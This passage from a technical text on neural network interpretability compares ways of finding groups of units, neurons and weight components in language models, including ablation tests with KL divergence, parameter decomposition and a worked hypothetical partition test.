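Each feature's input and output scores are based on the 20 tokens in the model's vocabulary that its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a listed token. Few features scored high on both. One feature, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another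 had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

By choosing features by output score, Arad and colleagues got steering results two to three times as good as those already published for sparse autoencoders. Only part of this gain comes from the choice of features. On the benchmark they used, the published scores for two layers were 0.19 and 0.14, and theirs were 0.55 and 0.47. Their method already scored 0.29 and 0.39 without selection, so selection improved the results by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

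The same reasoning applies to groups of units:

| Purpose | Grouping to start from | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what a layer represents | Activity or input sensitivity | Whether the groups survive a change of test data |
| Predict the effect of an edit or removal | Effect on the output, or ablation profiles | Whether other units can replace a group |
| Look for behaviour that no test has triggered | Weights | Whether any input makes the group matter |

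A researcher who keeps several partitions can nearly always find one that fits a favoured explanation. To avoid this, the researcher can write down what each partition predicts before running the test.

### Groups selected by effect and tested by removal

Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons that handle "an", selected groups by function and tested them causally on a large scale. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, without sorting them into tasks. For each prompt $x$, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's preferred next token, $\hat y$:

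$$a=\left|h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last position in the prompt. They kept the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

They then built a co-occurrence graph, linking two neurons if the pair appeared together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They divided the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

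To test the communities on another ten million prompts, they measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions, using the KL divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the next token before and after the removal,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and now gives it a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.69.

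A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Removing it had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, which shows that it is necessary. Keeping it while removing the other neurons in those layers could cause a divergence of at most 0.2, which shows that it is sufficient. Removing both the community and the other neurons had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this last test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. In all three tests, the researchers spared a few "always on" neurons that matter for a large share of prompts.

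The six "an" neurons lie in six layers with 86,016 neurons in total. On random prompts ending in "an", the results were:

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Six at random | Close to 0 for most prompts |

Removing the six neurons alone did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons. Perhaps some of the remaining neurons favour words that can't follow "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

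To see why the model tolerates losing any one of the six, Shilov and colleagues removed the other neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. The neuron in layer 14 was nearly sufficient on its own, with an average divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. But the other five could also compensate for its loss, keeping the divergence below 0.1. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

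For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if the community must pass in four or more layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. A community that passes accounts for what the neurons in those layers contribute, not for the whole prediction.

Some of this coverage could arise by chance. In a smaller run, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, while shuffling neurons between communities, with each community's size and layers kept the same, gave 2.9%. In the same run, scoring neurons by gradients alone led to 6.3% coverage, and scoring them by activation size alone led to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Highly active neurons are therefore a poor starting point for finding groups whose removal matters, at least in this model.

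The uncovered 90% or so has several possible explanations. Some predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons, or on directions that no small set of neurons captures. Others may depend on small groups that the method missed because the data had too few relevant prompts, the gradients were misleading, or the algorithm split the group. The method also looks only at the last position in the prompt, so it misses neurons that contribute at earlier positions. And some prompts can't pass because removing the neurons in the tested layers hardly changes the prediction. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model small groups can explain.

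### Dividing the weights instead of the units

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights but selects them by their causal role. An earlier example had two units, $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=a-b$, which mix two quantities needed for different tasks. With $a$ and $b$ as inputs, the weight matrix can be written as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

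The first component carries $a$ to both units and the second carries $b$. Deleting the first component removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact, which removing units cannot do.

The matrix could also be divided into its two rows, one per unit, which add up to it just as well. The first division has the advantage that when $b$ is zero, the network needs only the component for $a$, whereas it would need both rows under the second. If neither quantity were ever zero, counting the parts needed for each input couldn't distinguish the two divisions.

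Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, and trains those components to reproduce the network's output on their own. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including some that spanned several layers. But each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation.

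*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a stochastic version that requires less compute. Like the two above, its subcomponents each belong to a single weight matrix and have rank one, so each reads one direction and writes one direction. A small extra network learns how important each subcomponent is for each input, and random partial removals test whether those it rates as unimportant can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues used the method on slightly larger networks, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers.

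*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a further, adversarial version, which requires that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Suppose two subcomponents shift the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important. The method can't try every combination, so it searches for the partial removals that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

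This decomposition splits a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are in use and 205 are needed at an average position in the text. In one layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens, and both are spread over several attention heads. Partitioning the heads into groups can't isolate this mechanism, because the same heads also contain subcomponents with other functions.

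The reconstruction is imperfect. The original model's loss is 2.71, and keeping only the subcomponents judged important raises it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up only against a limited search for damaging removals. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such removals wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to have found the right level.

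In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Cao and colleagues got less encouraging results. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models, then asked another model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

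| Model | Adversarial method | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

This test isn't decisive, because a rival team ran the adversarial method and applied it to single matrices instead of a whole model. The rival team's own method selects components differently. It ties each component to a feature of the model's activations and requires the components to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, but doesn't train them to withstand removals, so it is closer to grouping by activity. Its components were still useful for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. The largest complete decomposition the team reports covers all 72 matrices of GPT-2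 small.

Components that are always active could be a problem at any scale. In the comments on the team's post, a reader worried that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find an always-active component, as it did for attention to recent tokens, but would have trouble separating many such circuits in one layer.

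### Grouping the parts of a decomposition

A mechanism may need several subcomponents from different matrices, so the subcomponents still have to be clustered after parameter decomposition. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ten ways of measuring their similarity on 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Grouping subcomponents that are important on the same inputs gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 with the known mechanisms. This is partly expected, since the parts that handle one input feature should be needed whenever it appears. Mayner had predicted that the best groups would come from output gradients, which show whether small changes to two subcomponents affect the output alike, but those groups scored −0.01, no better than shuffled groups.

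Mayner then tested groupings on the 67-million-parameter model by switching clusters on and off. In one test, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". With everything else off, the clusters selected from the joint-importance grouping restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while clusters from two gradient-based groupings restored almost none. But removing the joint-importance clusters disrupted unrelated text more, a drawback for precise edits. Joint importance was also uninformative on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, where it scored about zero and output gradients scored 0.36.

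### A working procedure

Mayner wrote down his predictions, included a shuffled control, chose the number of clusters for the language model on separate data, and reported that his main hypothesis had failed. The same approach works for comparing weight-based and function-based partitions of units.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher wants to predict how removing units will affect a digit classifier. The researcher divides the 64 units of one hidden layer into eight equal clusters, once by weights and once by activity. Clustering by weights groups units 1–8 together and units 9–16 together. Clustering by activity groups 1–4 with 9–12, and 5–8 with 13–16. The other clusters cross in the same way, so the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions is 0.36. The index is about zero for shuffled labels and at least 0.85 between repeat runs of the same method. The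 two partitions are therefore related, but they differ by more than noise.

Before removing any units, the researcher writes down what each partition predicts. If the weight-based clusters are the better guide, removing units 1–4 should reduce accuracy on the same digits as removing units 5–8. If the activity-based clusters are better, removing 1–4 should have a similar effect to removing 9–12, and removing 5–8 a similar effect to removing 13–16. The researcher also decides in advance to remove groups together if one seems to do nothing. The tests use new images and mean ablation.

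| Units removed | Loss on 3s (points) | Loss on 8s (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 22 | 2 |
| 9–12 | 19 | 3 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 17 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 and 13–16 | 4 | 41 |
| 5–8 and four random units | 5 | 20 |

Removing units 1–4 raises the loss on the same digit as removing units 9–12, as the activity-based partition predicted. Removing units 13–16 alone seems to have no effect, but removing them along with units 5–8 more than doubles the loss on 8s. Units 13–16 can apparently do part of the work of units 5–8 when those are missing, which also fits the activity-based partition. The weight-based partition predicted neither result. If the researcher had thought of the joint removal only after seeing the losses of 1, it would have been an attempt to rescue a failed prediction, and the test would have to be repeated on other units.

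Sixteen units are too few to judge a partition. The layer has 16 blocks of four units. The activity-based and weight-based partitions pair these blocks differently, and each gives eight predictions, one for each pair. If six of the activity-based predictions are correct and only one of the weight-based predictions is, the researcher should compare both counts with the results from random pairings of the same blocks, then report them with the ablation method and the images used. If neither partition does better than the random pairings, the next step is to test directions instead of units.

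The researcher also shouldn't discard the cluster of units 1–8 yet, because its strong connections may matter only for images missing from the test set, such as a 3 written over an 8. To test this, the researcher could search for images that activate all eight units and repeat the removals on them. If removing units 1–4 then hurts performance on the same images as removing units 5–8, the weight-based partition captured a real relationship that could not show up in the original test images.
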